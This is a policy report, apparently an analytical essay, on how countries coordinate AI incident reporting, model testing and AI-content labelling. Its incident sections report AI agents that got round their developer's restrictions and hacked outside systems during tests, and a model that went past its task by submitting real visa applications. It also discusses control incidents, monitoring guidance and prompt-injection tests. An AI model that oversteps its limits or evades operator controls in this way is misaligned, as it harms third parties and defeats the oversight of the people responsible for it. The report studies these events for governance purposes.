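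*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that California officials said the breach did not reach the state's threshold for mandatory reports. Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why it might not. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, so only the category on deception could apply. The agents certainly got round OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have used every available means to finish the task without hiding anything. The test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed setting, so the law's exception for tests that provoke deception probably does not apply. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because the law is concerned with mass casualties and the breach caused limited losses.

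Arnold and Llerena object to the structure of this definition. A company or an official often cannot tell whether an agent was deceptive, or what its behaviour means for public safety, without an investigation. But the law requires the report that would start the investigation only once those questions have been answered. New York and Illinois will apply the same definition from 2027, so a similar breach there next spring would probably never trigger their 72-hour deadlines.

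In the EU, OpenAI notified the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but it is disputed whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the breach, because it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this breach was reportable but future ones may not be. Herbosch sits on the panel of experts that advises the AI Office, so his reading may be close to the Commission's. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that other lawyers argue the Act does not apply to testing at all, because it exempts research.

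The AI Office, which gained powers to enforce the rules on 2 August, acted before lawyers had settled this. Constantin cites a Euronews report that the office judged the documents from OpenAI, and those from Anthropic about other incidents, to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. According to Euronews, the Commission is now investigating both companies. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and model monitoring, but did not name the recipients.

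A developer in OpenAI's position would probably not have had to report the incident under China's measures on generative AI. The measures exempt organisations that have not offered the system to the public in China, which would cover an unreleased model in an internal test. China's four-hour cybersecurity reporting rule would apply to the hacked platform if the breach was serious enough, but not to the company whose agents hacked it.

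The breach fits the OECD's form easily. The submitter would tick "direct cause" and "economic/property", choose a severity grade and attach the public statements. The form also has a box for people with no connection to either company. But nobody is required to file it, and the binding rules don't describe the event well.

### Words and duties

Some of these disagreements are only about words. If two authorities receive the same account of an event but file it under different headings, a table of equivalents would solve the problem, much as the drug regulators' converter translates between versions of their form. A table would not help if only one authority receives the account, because the two legal systems differ on what a company owes the public.

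In October 2026, three American agencies issued guidance that added another set of terms. The main term, as Hoefer describes it, is the "super intelligence control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. An event does not count if an outsider tricked the agent, because the agencies treat the outsider as the main cause. They distinguish a control incident, where the AI system is the source of the problem, from a cybersecurity incident, where a computer system is the target. The breach of Hugging Face was both kinds of incident. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

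The OECD would call many of these near misses hazards, and an official could translate one term into the other with some loss of detail. Between May and August 2026, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form found the real one online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department processed none of them. This looks like a control incident under the American guidance, but it is probably a hazard under the OECD's definitions because any harm is hard to identify. The two differ in vocabulary, and a shared file could hold both labels.

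Neither California nor the EU clearly requires a company to report the same episode. The disagreement here is about how much a company must disclose when its system fails but does little harm. Supporters of a low threshold think the public has a right to know that a safeguard failed, or at least that governments need to know before somebody dies. Legislators in the American states chose a high threshold. Arnold and Llerena find this hard to justify when a report needs little more than a date and a short summary, which a company could write in an afternoon.

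The dispute about the scope of the EU's AI Act mixes the two kinds of disagreement. Lawyers are arguing over the meaning of "serious incident", but the outcome will decide whether companies must report breaches during testing. A dispute over a word can therefore involve a large switching loss if one reading costs companies much more than the other.

American politicians did not defend OpenAI's right to keep quiet, which suggests that Europe and America do not have conflicting values about corporate secrecy. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent the company 16 questions about the breach and called it reckless to have continued testing after staff noticed the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). In October the White House's AI task force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The high threshold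 in the state laws looks more like the result of weighing costs to companies against benefits to the public than a difference in values. If so, the difference between the American states and the EU is a distributional conflict that legislators could reduce by amending the laws, and the firm value conflict is limited to content and rights.

### The recipient and what follows

Countries do not need to agree on a single recipient for incident reports. A company can report to both Brussels and Sacramento, and neither authority loses anything when the other is also informed. The benefit comes from authorities sharing reports with each other, which they seldom do. Arnold and Llerena point out that some American state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. They consider this a mistake, because the federal government would handle any threat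 to national security. The EU's AI Act does allow the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with other countries if they first sign confidentiality agreements.

Who receives the reports also affects who will trust the system. In the United States, Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Department of War, is in charge of designing the federal process. A foreign company might hesitate to send details of its safety failures to a defence ministry, and a foreign government might hesitate more. Bucknall and colleagues' worry about exposing secrets to a rival applies here, although nobody objects in principle to having an American recipient.

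In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no working criteria in existing rules for when a national authority should escalate an incident, and they propose a common framework. Like the OECD's experts, they would leave each country free to decide how to respond.

Countries differ most in what happens after a report arrives. Companies that fail to report under the EU's Act risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, they could also face orders, restrictions on distribution, withdrawal of the product and claims from affected users. In the United States, no federal law clearly requires a company to report a breakout. Fischer and Presta explain that the main hacking law is unlikely to cover one, because prosecutors must prove that somebody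 intentionally accessed a computer without permission, which is difficult when an AI system acted by itself.

Both the OECD framework and the proposal by Gomez and colleagues leave this divergence in place. That is sensible for the reporting form but works less well for the duty to disclose, because companies decide what to reveal partly based on what they expect to happen to them afterwards.

### The price of candour

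Even when all companies support a duty to report incidents, it needs enforcement, because each developer benefits from learning how its rivals' safeguards failed but would rather not disclose its own failures. The company usually knows about an incident first, so it is also the first to judge whether the incident must be reported, as a state is under the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents.

A company may expect to save money by hiding an incident if exposure is unlikely. To use invented numbers, suppose a company finds that its agent has broken into an outside system and nobody else has noticed. Admitting it will cost 10 in lawyers, inquiries and lost business. If the company keeps quiet and the breach comes out anyway, it will pay 25, because concealment adds a fine and a scandal. Keeping quiet is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 10/25, or 40 per cent.

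Admitting an incident can expose a company to investigation. Besides Hawley's questions and the AI Office's requests, OpenAI received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, who wanted to know whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law, Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Arnold and Llerena conclude that as long as reporting stays voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Hoefer explains that this happens because a good report states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which are the same facts a plaintiff or prosecutor would want.

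OpenAI is an imperfect example of this, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and somebody might have traced it. The politicians might also have reacted the same way however they had heard of the breach. Staying silent can also hurt a company. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. OpenAI's delay in Australia ended with a public apology. These cases show that companies sometimes get caught, but nobody knows how many incidents have stayed secret.

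Governments are also tempted to conceal incidents, as in the earlier table of disclosing and concealing countries. Forwarding a company's report abroad gives foreign regulators grounds to investigate that company, and it may reveal to a rival what the models can do. But a breakout like the one at Hugging Face is harder to conceal than most incidents, because the victim can report it.

### GovAI's proposals

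When GovAI published its brief in September 2026, the year's breakouts had come to light only through independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that had been hacked, and voluntary statements by AI firms. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, so the brief treats this as evidence of gaps in those laws. Its seven recommendations address different parts of the problem.

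Two proposals would widen the reporting threshold. GovAI wants mandatory reports to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The second change would have clearly covered the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an evaluation. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report whatever is most likely to change a government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure, whether or not anyone can classify it as deception or loss of control.

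Two more recommendations concern evidence. One would require developers to preserve specified data, and the other would provide more reliable ways to establish whose agent did something. Both raise the chance of exposure in the calculation above, because an investigator would find the logs intact and a victim could trace an intruder to its owner.

GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU's rules do not require such investigations, nor do they require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders investigate, but GovAI notes that the investigations' limited scope left important questions open. Under a related recommendation, developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, and officials would check that they did so and share the lesson.

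The remaining proposal is to test safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and honestly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had suggested the same thing in 2024, arguing that developers will hold back information that increases their legal risk. Suppose that, in the invented example, a safe harbour reduces the company's loss from admitting an incident from 10 to 3, while its loss from being found out stays at 25. The company would then do better by staying silent only if the chance of being found out is below 12 per cent.

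This helps less with near misses. If nobody outside the company was affected, the chance of exposure might be 2 per cent. The expected loss from silence would then be 0.5, so a company would do better to stay silent even if it lost only 3 by reporting. Companies could therefore easily ignore a duty to report near misses unless it came with a strong safe harbour or someone inside the company was able to speak.

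Liability is one reason companies take care, so a safe harbour that is too broad would let them escape liability for recklessness by reporting it. The protection would have to cover the act of reporting but not the conduct reported, and courts would have to keep the two apart. The European Commission offers much weaker protection. It states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the report can still lead to a formal investigation. Independent investigations also conflict with a safe harbour, because the more thorough their published findings are, the more they help people sue. GovAI's word "piloting" is appropriate, since nobody yet knows how developers would respond.

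Arnold and Llerena suggest easier ways to reduce the burden of reporting. Companies could report less urgent matters at regular intervals, and governments could let them pool and anonymise what they report. In an emergency, a short notice would be enough until the company had contained the problem.

### What governments agreed in autumn 2026

The season's international steps made the most progress on vocabulary and communication channels, as sorting the issues into coordination problems and value conflicts would suggest. On 25 September, at the end of a state visit by Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the United States and China would open a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials had discussed early warnings of threats beforehand, and that the next round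 of talks was due by November.

Two rivals can want a channel for reporting incidents without trusting each other. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese network, officials in Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and neither government wants a misunderstanding to lead to retaliation. Stein calls this kind of problem a dilemma of common aversions, and a convention may be enough to solve it. But a voluntary channel creates no duty to report, so a government could use it to explain accidents the other side had already noticed and stay silent about any others.

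The task force, which President Trump named the Super Intelligence Force, held its first formal meeting in mid-October and put Michael in charge of the reporting process. It announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but no federal law clearly requires this. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency published their voluntary guidance on control incidents. It asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did, look for root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system. It also creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. A company that followed the guidance would already do much of what GovAI wants, but there is no penalty for not following it.

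Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a cross-border incident-reporting pilot on 28 October at a virtual meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), his model is aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Participants would first agree on common categories and what information to record, then look for secure ways to exchange it, and only then consider a wider framework. Reports would come from AI developers and from governments and businesses that use AI.

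This lets more people report incidents. A hospital or a bank that sees a model misbehave has much less to lose by reporting it than the company that built the model, so a scheme for users avoids part of the enforcement problem. It would also put the common categories to use, since several countries would be reading the same files. However, Wong's first step repeats work that the OECD finished in December 2024, and he himself urged participants to build on existing efforts. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that the hosts, Finland and Norway, promised talks among experts but gave no timetable and did not say that the pilot would go ahead.

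Nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November. The signatories include France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning, and call rapid alert systems essential, according to the text reproduced in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

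The declaration's wording becomes weaker as it becomes more specific. The signatories "recognize the value" of aligning their classification of incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones, including signals that come before any harm. They agree only to explore whether a mechanism for doing this would help and what it might cover. The declaration sets no threshold, deadline or penalty, as the sorting predicts for an enforcement problem where outsiders cannot yet check compliance.

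In one firmer promise, policymakers "commit to offer" secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Employees often know about near misses that no outsider could detect, so these channels could raise the chance of exposure where it is now lowest. Each of the nine governments can set up a channel without waiting for the others or agreeing with them on what an incident is.

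## Can countries agree on how to test AI models?

Unlike incident reports, which cover what has already gone wrong, testing can find a dangerous ability in a model before anyone uses it, and many governments want such tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy found that even the United States and China share the principle, so countries still have to agree on the test itself.

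Three of the fixed layers carry over easily to testing. The format is how testers run and report a test. The threshold is the score that counts as too high and what happens when a model reaches it. The recipient is whoever sees the results. Unlike an accident form, testing also requires decisions about what to test for and who may do the testing.

### How to run a test

Most of the practical work has taken place in a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), dropping the word "safety". The British government, which took over as coordinator, said in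 *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

Members have published three joint exercises.

| Date | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, a multilingual benchmark | 14 in the multilingual benchmark |
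| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Requests involving privacy, violent crime, other crime and intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model out of its safeguards | 10 |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed models as agents, two more for hacking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking | 9 for fraud and leaks |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise on old, easy benchmarks because they wanted to learn how to test together, not to learn about the model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the same model scored 96.4 per cent on school mathematics in the American test, 94.8 per cent in the British one and 89.9 per cent in the Singaporean one. The teams compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the answer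 from the model's text and how much text it let the model write while reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent.

Their reading comprehension results also differed, with 82.7 for the Americans, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the British, but this time nobody had made a mistake. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the others had used basic ones, so the three scores measured slightly different things. Testers should work hard on the instructions if they want to know the most a model can do, but perhaps not if they want to know how it serves ordinary users.

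In the second exercise, Singapore led eight other participants, who translated over 6,000 prompts. The safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English. An AI model graded the answers and people checked its grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the people disagreed with the AI judge on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning but still gave harmful content, which the AI judge had graded as acceptable.

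The third exercise, on agents, was the largest, with about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools for fraud and leaks alone. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, the safer of the two agents passed at most about 57 per cent of the tasks in any language. One AI judge disagreed with human graders on about 23 per cent of cases, and the other on about 28 per cent. In the hacking tests, faults in the simulated computers affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed, so a team that read only the final scores would have mistaken some of those faults for a lack of skill.

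This work led the members to agree on eight points of common practice by February 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Among other things, testers should state their purpose before they start, report how uncertain their results are, and publish enough for others to repeat the test. The members did not agree on how flexible a report template should be. In July 2026 they issued their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It settles the problem from the reading test by saying that testers should always grade answers in the same way but may adapt their instructions to each model if they want to see its best performance.

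This is close to what the sorting predicts for a pure coordination problem. Technical staff did the work, and none of them seems to have defended a way of extracting answers as a matter of national principle. But the guidance did not come until 20 months after the first exercise, and it covers only tests that a computer grades automatically. NAAIMES leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. The delay seems to be mainly because nobody yet knows the best way to run such tests.

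There is also a small distributional conflict, because the joint guidance builds on an American draft, AI 800-2, which the standards institute NIST wrote about automated benchmark tests. NIST (2026) said that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for sound measurement. The other members accepted the draft as a base, so they probably lost little. The United States helped to lead the first exercise but does not appear among the participants in the second or third.

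The NIST draft is voluntary. NIST took comments on it until 31 March 2026, and the network's July guidance still linked to the draft.

Formal international standards are at an earlier stage. ISO and the IEC, its sister body for electrical standards, are writing a series on AI testing, numbered 42119. Part 2, published in November 2025, applies an older series on software testing to AI (ISO, 2025). Part 3, on checking that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose, is listed as a final draft in ISO's catalogue (ISO, 2026). ISO registered the project for part 7, on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, in April 2025. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by the certification company SGS, still listed part 7 as under development in January, along with a part on systems that generate text.

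The European Union has a stronger reason to hurry, because regulators presume that a company following a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, complies with the matching part of the AI Act. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the European Commission announced the first such standard for high-risk AI on 19 October 2026. The standard, EN 18286, covers companies' quality management, so it does not settle how to test frontier models. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

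Some older worries about leaving political choices to private committees apply to AI standards. On 27 November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the writing of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Outside scrutiny would be less necessary if the committees were making only technical choices, such as which file format to use.

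### What to test for

Western institutes have concentrated on a few severe dangers. In April 2024 the British institute tested public models for hacking, knowledge of chemistry and biology that could help an attacker, weak safeguards and the ability to act autonomously, according to UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report*. The EU's code of practice for the most powerful models lists four risks developers must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attack; and harmful manipulation. In August 2026, weeks after that summer's breakouts, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

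China's tests for public chatbots have mostly checked for forbidden content. The national standard on the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and the second covers discrimination. The others include breaches of privacy and intellectual property. A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks. An earlier benchmark from a state-linked institute included hazardous chemicals, but classified them under content security.

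How officials classify a risk affects how they test for it. If they treat nerve gas as forbidden content, the natural test is to ask the model about it and see whether it refuses. If they treat it as a dangerous capability, they first remove or bypass the refusals, then measure whether the answers would help someone make it. A model that knows almost no chemistry but talks freely about poisons would fail the Chinese kind of test, which checks for refusals, and pass the Western kind, which measures capability. These results would be reversed for a model that knows a lot of chemistry but refuses to answer.

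Chinese institutions have since moved closer to the Western list. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory also tested various models for hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, and concluded that none had crossed its red lines. In September 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee issued the second version of a national framework for AI safety governance, which covers the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the loss of human control. But at the end of 2025 these concerns appeared only in research and guidance, and the questions a company had to prepare before launching a chatbot were still mainly about content.

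The value conflict is narrower than the two lists suggest. No Western government would adopt a test that marks a model down for criticising the Communist Party, and the Chinese government would not drop it. But both sides oppose AI help with nerve gas, and each could add a test for it without giving up its own list. For weapons tests, the obstacle is the security risk that Bucknall and colleagues identified in sharing test techniques with a rival.

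The lists also overlap on ordinary matters such as privacy and intellectual property, which are in the Chinese standard and were in the network's second exercise. But countries can share a test on these topics only as far as their laws agree. In the second exercise, Canadian testers judged the Cantonese answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Vij and colleagues report that one prompt, about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, no longer tested for anything illegal because Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The testers did not disagree over principle and wanted only a better prompt, but the case shows how a difference in law can affect test questions that look purely technical.

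Countries may also disagree about what counts as a good answer. For the exercise on agents in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) defined a pass in advance. An agent failed if it carried out even part of a harmful request, or if it refused a harmless task because somebody had hidden a malicious instruction in a file it was reading. A more cautious government might have counted that refusal as a pass.

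### What score is too high

Suppose that two countries give the same model the same 100 hacking tasks under the same conditions, and it completes 83. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), uses this score as an example. The model might do better or worse on other tasks of the same kind, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89.

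Both countries use the same test and get the same score, and both have decided that a model which can complete more than 86 per cent of such tasks needs extra safeguards before release. Country A wants proof that the model is safe, so it holds the model back because it might be able to complete as many as 89 per cent of the tasks. Country B wants proof that the model is dangerous, so it allows the release because nobody has shown that the model can complete more than 86 per cent.

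A bigger test could end this disagreement. If the model completed 830 tasks out of 1,000, the interval would shrink to between about 81 and 85 percent, and both countries would release it.

Now suppose that the two governments know the score exactly and must choose the threshold. Both estimate that releasing a model with this ability adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack costing $100 billion, which averages $100 million a year. Both also expect the model to bring benefits worth $300 million a year. Country B compares the two averages and allows the release. Country A thinks a disaster on this scale is ten times as bad as its dollar cost suggests, because people would die and some institutions might never recover. It weighs $1 billion a year against $300 million and blocks the release. More test questions cannot resolve this disagreement, since both governments understand the results.

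This is a value conflict if A would rather block such models alone than share B's threshold. It would be a distributional conflict if A had a smaller AI industry and less to gain from the release, because B could then offer A a share of the benefits. A may also gain little by blocking the model without B. If the developer lets anyone download the model, an attacker in B can use it against a hospital in A. The two-number model leaves out this cross-border harm, which gives A a reason to bargain with B.

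Existing rules differ widely on pass marks. The Chinese standard sets numerical ones. Testers sample a model's answers to at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice set their own acceptable levels of risk, which the AI Office can challenge.

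NAAIMES has not tried to bridge this gap and places the interpretation of results outside the scope of its guidance. The sorting predicts this silence where values conflict, but ignorance would also produce it. For many of these tests, nobody can say with confidence how much danger a score of 83 represents, so even governments in full agreement might be reluctant to put a number in a document. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institute sensibly suggests that testers first establish whose decision the test will inform and which results would change it. Two countries that did this before a joint test would find out early whether they disagreed about the risk or only about the evidence.

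### Common questions, private pass marks

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, has agreed on questions for companies to answer but not on what counts as passing. During Japan's presidency in 2023, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. At the G7's request, the OECD then wrote a reporting framework, which opened in February 2025, for organisations to describe publicly how they carry out the code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first year, as did Japanese companies such as NTT, NEC and Fujitsu.

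Version 2.0 followed in late May 2026. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) describes the changes and the first results. The questions fall under seven themes, starting with identifying and evaluating risks. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so readers can count how many organisations claim a practice and see what each means by it. The OECD also simplified the form to attract small companies and firms that deploy AI as well as those that develop it.

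Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, compared with 25 in all of 2025. The increase is a good sign for the format, although some organisations may have reported in both years. Still, 31 is a modest number compared with how many companies build or deploy advanced AI. The organisations chose to report, so their practices are likely to be better than average. The OECD will analyse the reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

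Even perfect answers would not show which models are safe enough. Suppose two developers both tick a box saying they test for hacking ability before release. One might delay a model that completes half of the hacking tasks, while the other might release a model that completes nine in ten after adding a filter. A reader could see the difference only if both developers had explained their thresholds in the free text, and nothing obliges them to use the same measure.

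That is shared vocabulary, the lowest level of convergence, and it was probably the most the G7 could get from a voluntary scheme. It still has some use, because a government that later wants to set a pass mark can see what companies already do, and the companies will be used to answering in the same order.

### Who may test

Most governments have no right to test a model before its release, so they need the developer's consent. When the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, they had access for a limited period and gave their findings to the company before the launch. NIST describes their tests as separate but complementary. Each institute could therefore use its own methods without having to share them in full. The American framework for hacking tests is also voluntary, and the Paris declaration of November 2026 promises outside testing only "where appropriate".

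Private evaluators have even fewer powers. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access, and raises the question of how to make sure the results are useful. An evaluator who sees only what a company selects may report honestly on a version of the model that no customer will use.

Allies have little trouble agreeing on who should test a model. Britain loses little if an American institute also tests it, and a developer would rather go through one set of tests than ten. Trusting the results is harder. To accept a Kenyan test in place of its own, France needs to know that the Kenyan team tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and the three institutes differed on this in 2024. This is partly why the network wrote its guidance for third-party evaluators. Agreement is still possible, since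 OECD members did agree to accept one another's chemical test data.

Choosing a tester is much harder between rival countries. An institute that tests a model closely learns what it can do, and perhaps how to break it. The United States and China would be very unlikely to give each other's state laboratories early access to their best unreleased models. They would object to this risk even if they agreed on the test and the pass mark.

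### Who sees the results

Testers usually favour openness because it lets others check their work. ISED recommends publishing as much as possible but withholding three things. The first is dangerous material in the test, such as correct answers to questions about making weapons. The second is any technique that got past a model's safeguards, because others could use a full account to do the same until the developer fixed the fault. The third is part of any test set, because otherwise developers will end up training new models on the questions, on purpose or by accident, and the scores will no longer be meaningful.

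Test questions can end up in a model's training data without anyone trying to cheat, because developers have trouble keeping out questions that are on the internet. A government that shared its private questions with ten others would have to trust all of them, and the developers they work with, to keep the questions secret. If one leaked them, the others might not notice for some time, because a model trained on the questions would look like a better model.

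ISED therefore proposes different versions for different readers. The public would get a description of the method and the main findings. Trusted bodies, including the members of the network, could receive more sensitive details under controls. Developers would get the weaknesses in full so they could fix them.

The joint exercises avoided most of these difficulties because the institutes used mainly public benchmarks, relied heavily on models that anyone could download, and in the second and third exercises did not say which model had produced which scores. Starting with less sensitive material was reasonable, but it gives little evidence of whether the institutes would share a finding that a new model from one member's leading company could help to build a weapon. The company would want the finding kept quiet until it had a fix, its government might treat it as a military secret, and the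 other nine members would want to know at once.

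## Is labelling AI-generated content a technical matter?

A label on AI-generated content is useless unless strangers can read it, unlike the results of a model test, which governments may have to keep secret. Many governments want such labels because of convincing fakes. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reports more than 120 million views for videos in which a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the founder of the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, complained about traffic jams and made vulgar insults. Attaching a label to a file is mostly a technical matter, but deciding whom it identifies, who must look for it and which jokes can go without it is mostly not.

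### Three ways to mark a file

The simplest mark is a visible label. China's mandatory standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, requires a video to open with a caption at the edge or corner of the frame, stating that AI generated or synthesised it. The letters must be at least 5 per cent as tall as the frame's shortest side, and the caption must stay up for at least two seconds. Audio can instead carry the Morse code for "AI" as a short rhythm. People can notice a visible label without software, but cropping it out takes little skill.

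Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. The main specification for signing it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group launched in 2021, which calls the signed record Content Credentials. A program that creates an image records what made it and when, computes a short code from the file's contents, and signs the result with a private key. A platform that receives the image computes the code again and checks the signature against a certificate that names the signer. If somebody has altered the file, the codes no longer match. The group preferred existing technology to new inventions (C2PA, 2025), so it uses the same type of certificate that secures websites.

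A file's Content Credentials record can list cropping, translation, redaction and the use of AI to create or edit the file, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). C2PA says it can also include the prompts and reference images used to make a picture. Software that reads the record does not detect AI. According to IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, such software only extracts what the creator or publisher put there and checks for tampering. A file with no record may therefore be an ordinary photograph or an AI image that has lost its record. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study from the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that a screenshot, a format conversion or an upload to another platform can be enough to remove it.

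A watermark hides a signal in the content itself. In text, for example, a language model usually has several plausible next words. At each step, a watermarking model uses a secret key to divide its vocabulary differently into two halves, and slightly favours words from one of them. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would fall in the favoured half, give or take 7. If 140 do, the excess is nearly six times the usual variation, too large to plausibly be chance. Image watermarks shift pixels in a pattern that only a matching detector can find.

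A watermark is part of the image itself, so it can survive a screenshot. But it carries much less information than metadata, and strong compression or redrawing by another AI model can destroy it. A platform also needs the right detector, usually one from the company whose model generated the content.

### The rules in four places

| | China | European Union | California | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
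| In force since | September 2025 | August 2026, or December 2026 for older systems | August 2026 | February 2026 |
| Content that needs a hidden mark | All AI-made content, including text | AI-made or manipulated audio, images, video and text | AI-made images, video and audio | Audio and visual content that looks real |
| Who adds it | AI services, then platforms | Companies that provide the AI system | Providers with over 1 million monthly users | Services that offer generating tools |
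| What it must contain | AI status, name or code of the service, content number, and the same two details for the platform | A machine-readable sign that the content is AI-made | Provider, system and version, time and date, unique identifier | A unique identifier for the service, where feasible |
| Penalty | Set by other laws | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | Loss of immunity for users' content |

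China also requires a visible label wherever content might mislead the public. Its labelling measures leave penalties to other laws, and regulators have used several of these (*Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, translated in AGORA, 2025). In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration warned and penalised those responsible for three ByteDance services over missing labels, without giving details (Reuters, *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling*, 2026). In September it published the case of a WeChat mini-program that lacked both visible and hidden labels. The authorities ordered the program offline, though it had also skipped a required security assessment (HexCode, *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*, 2026).

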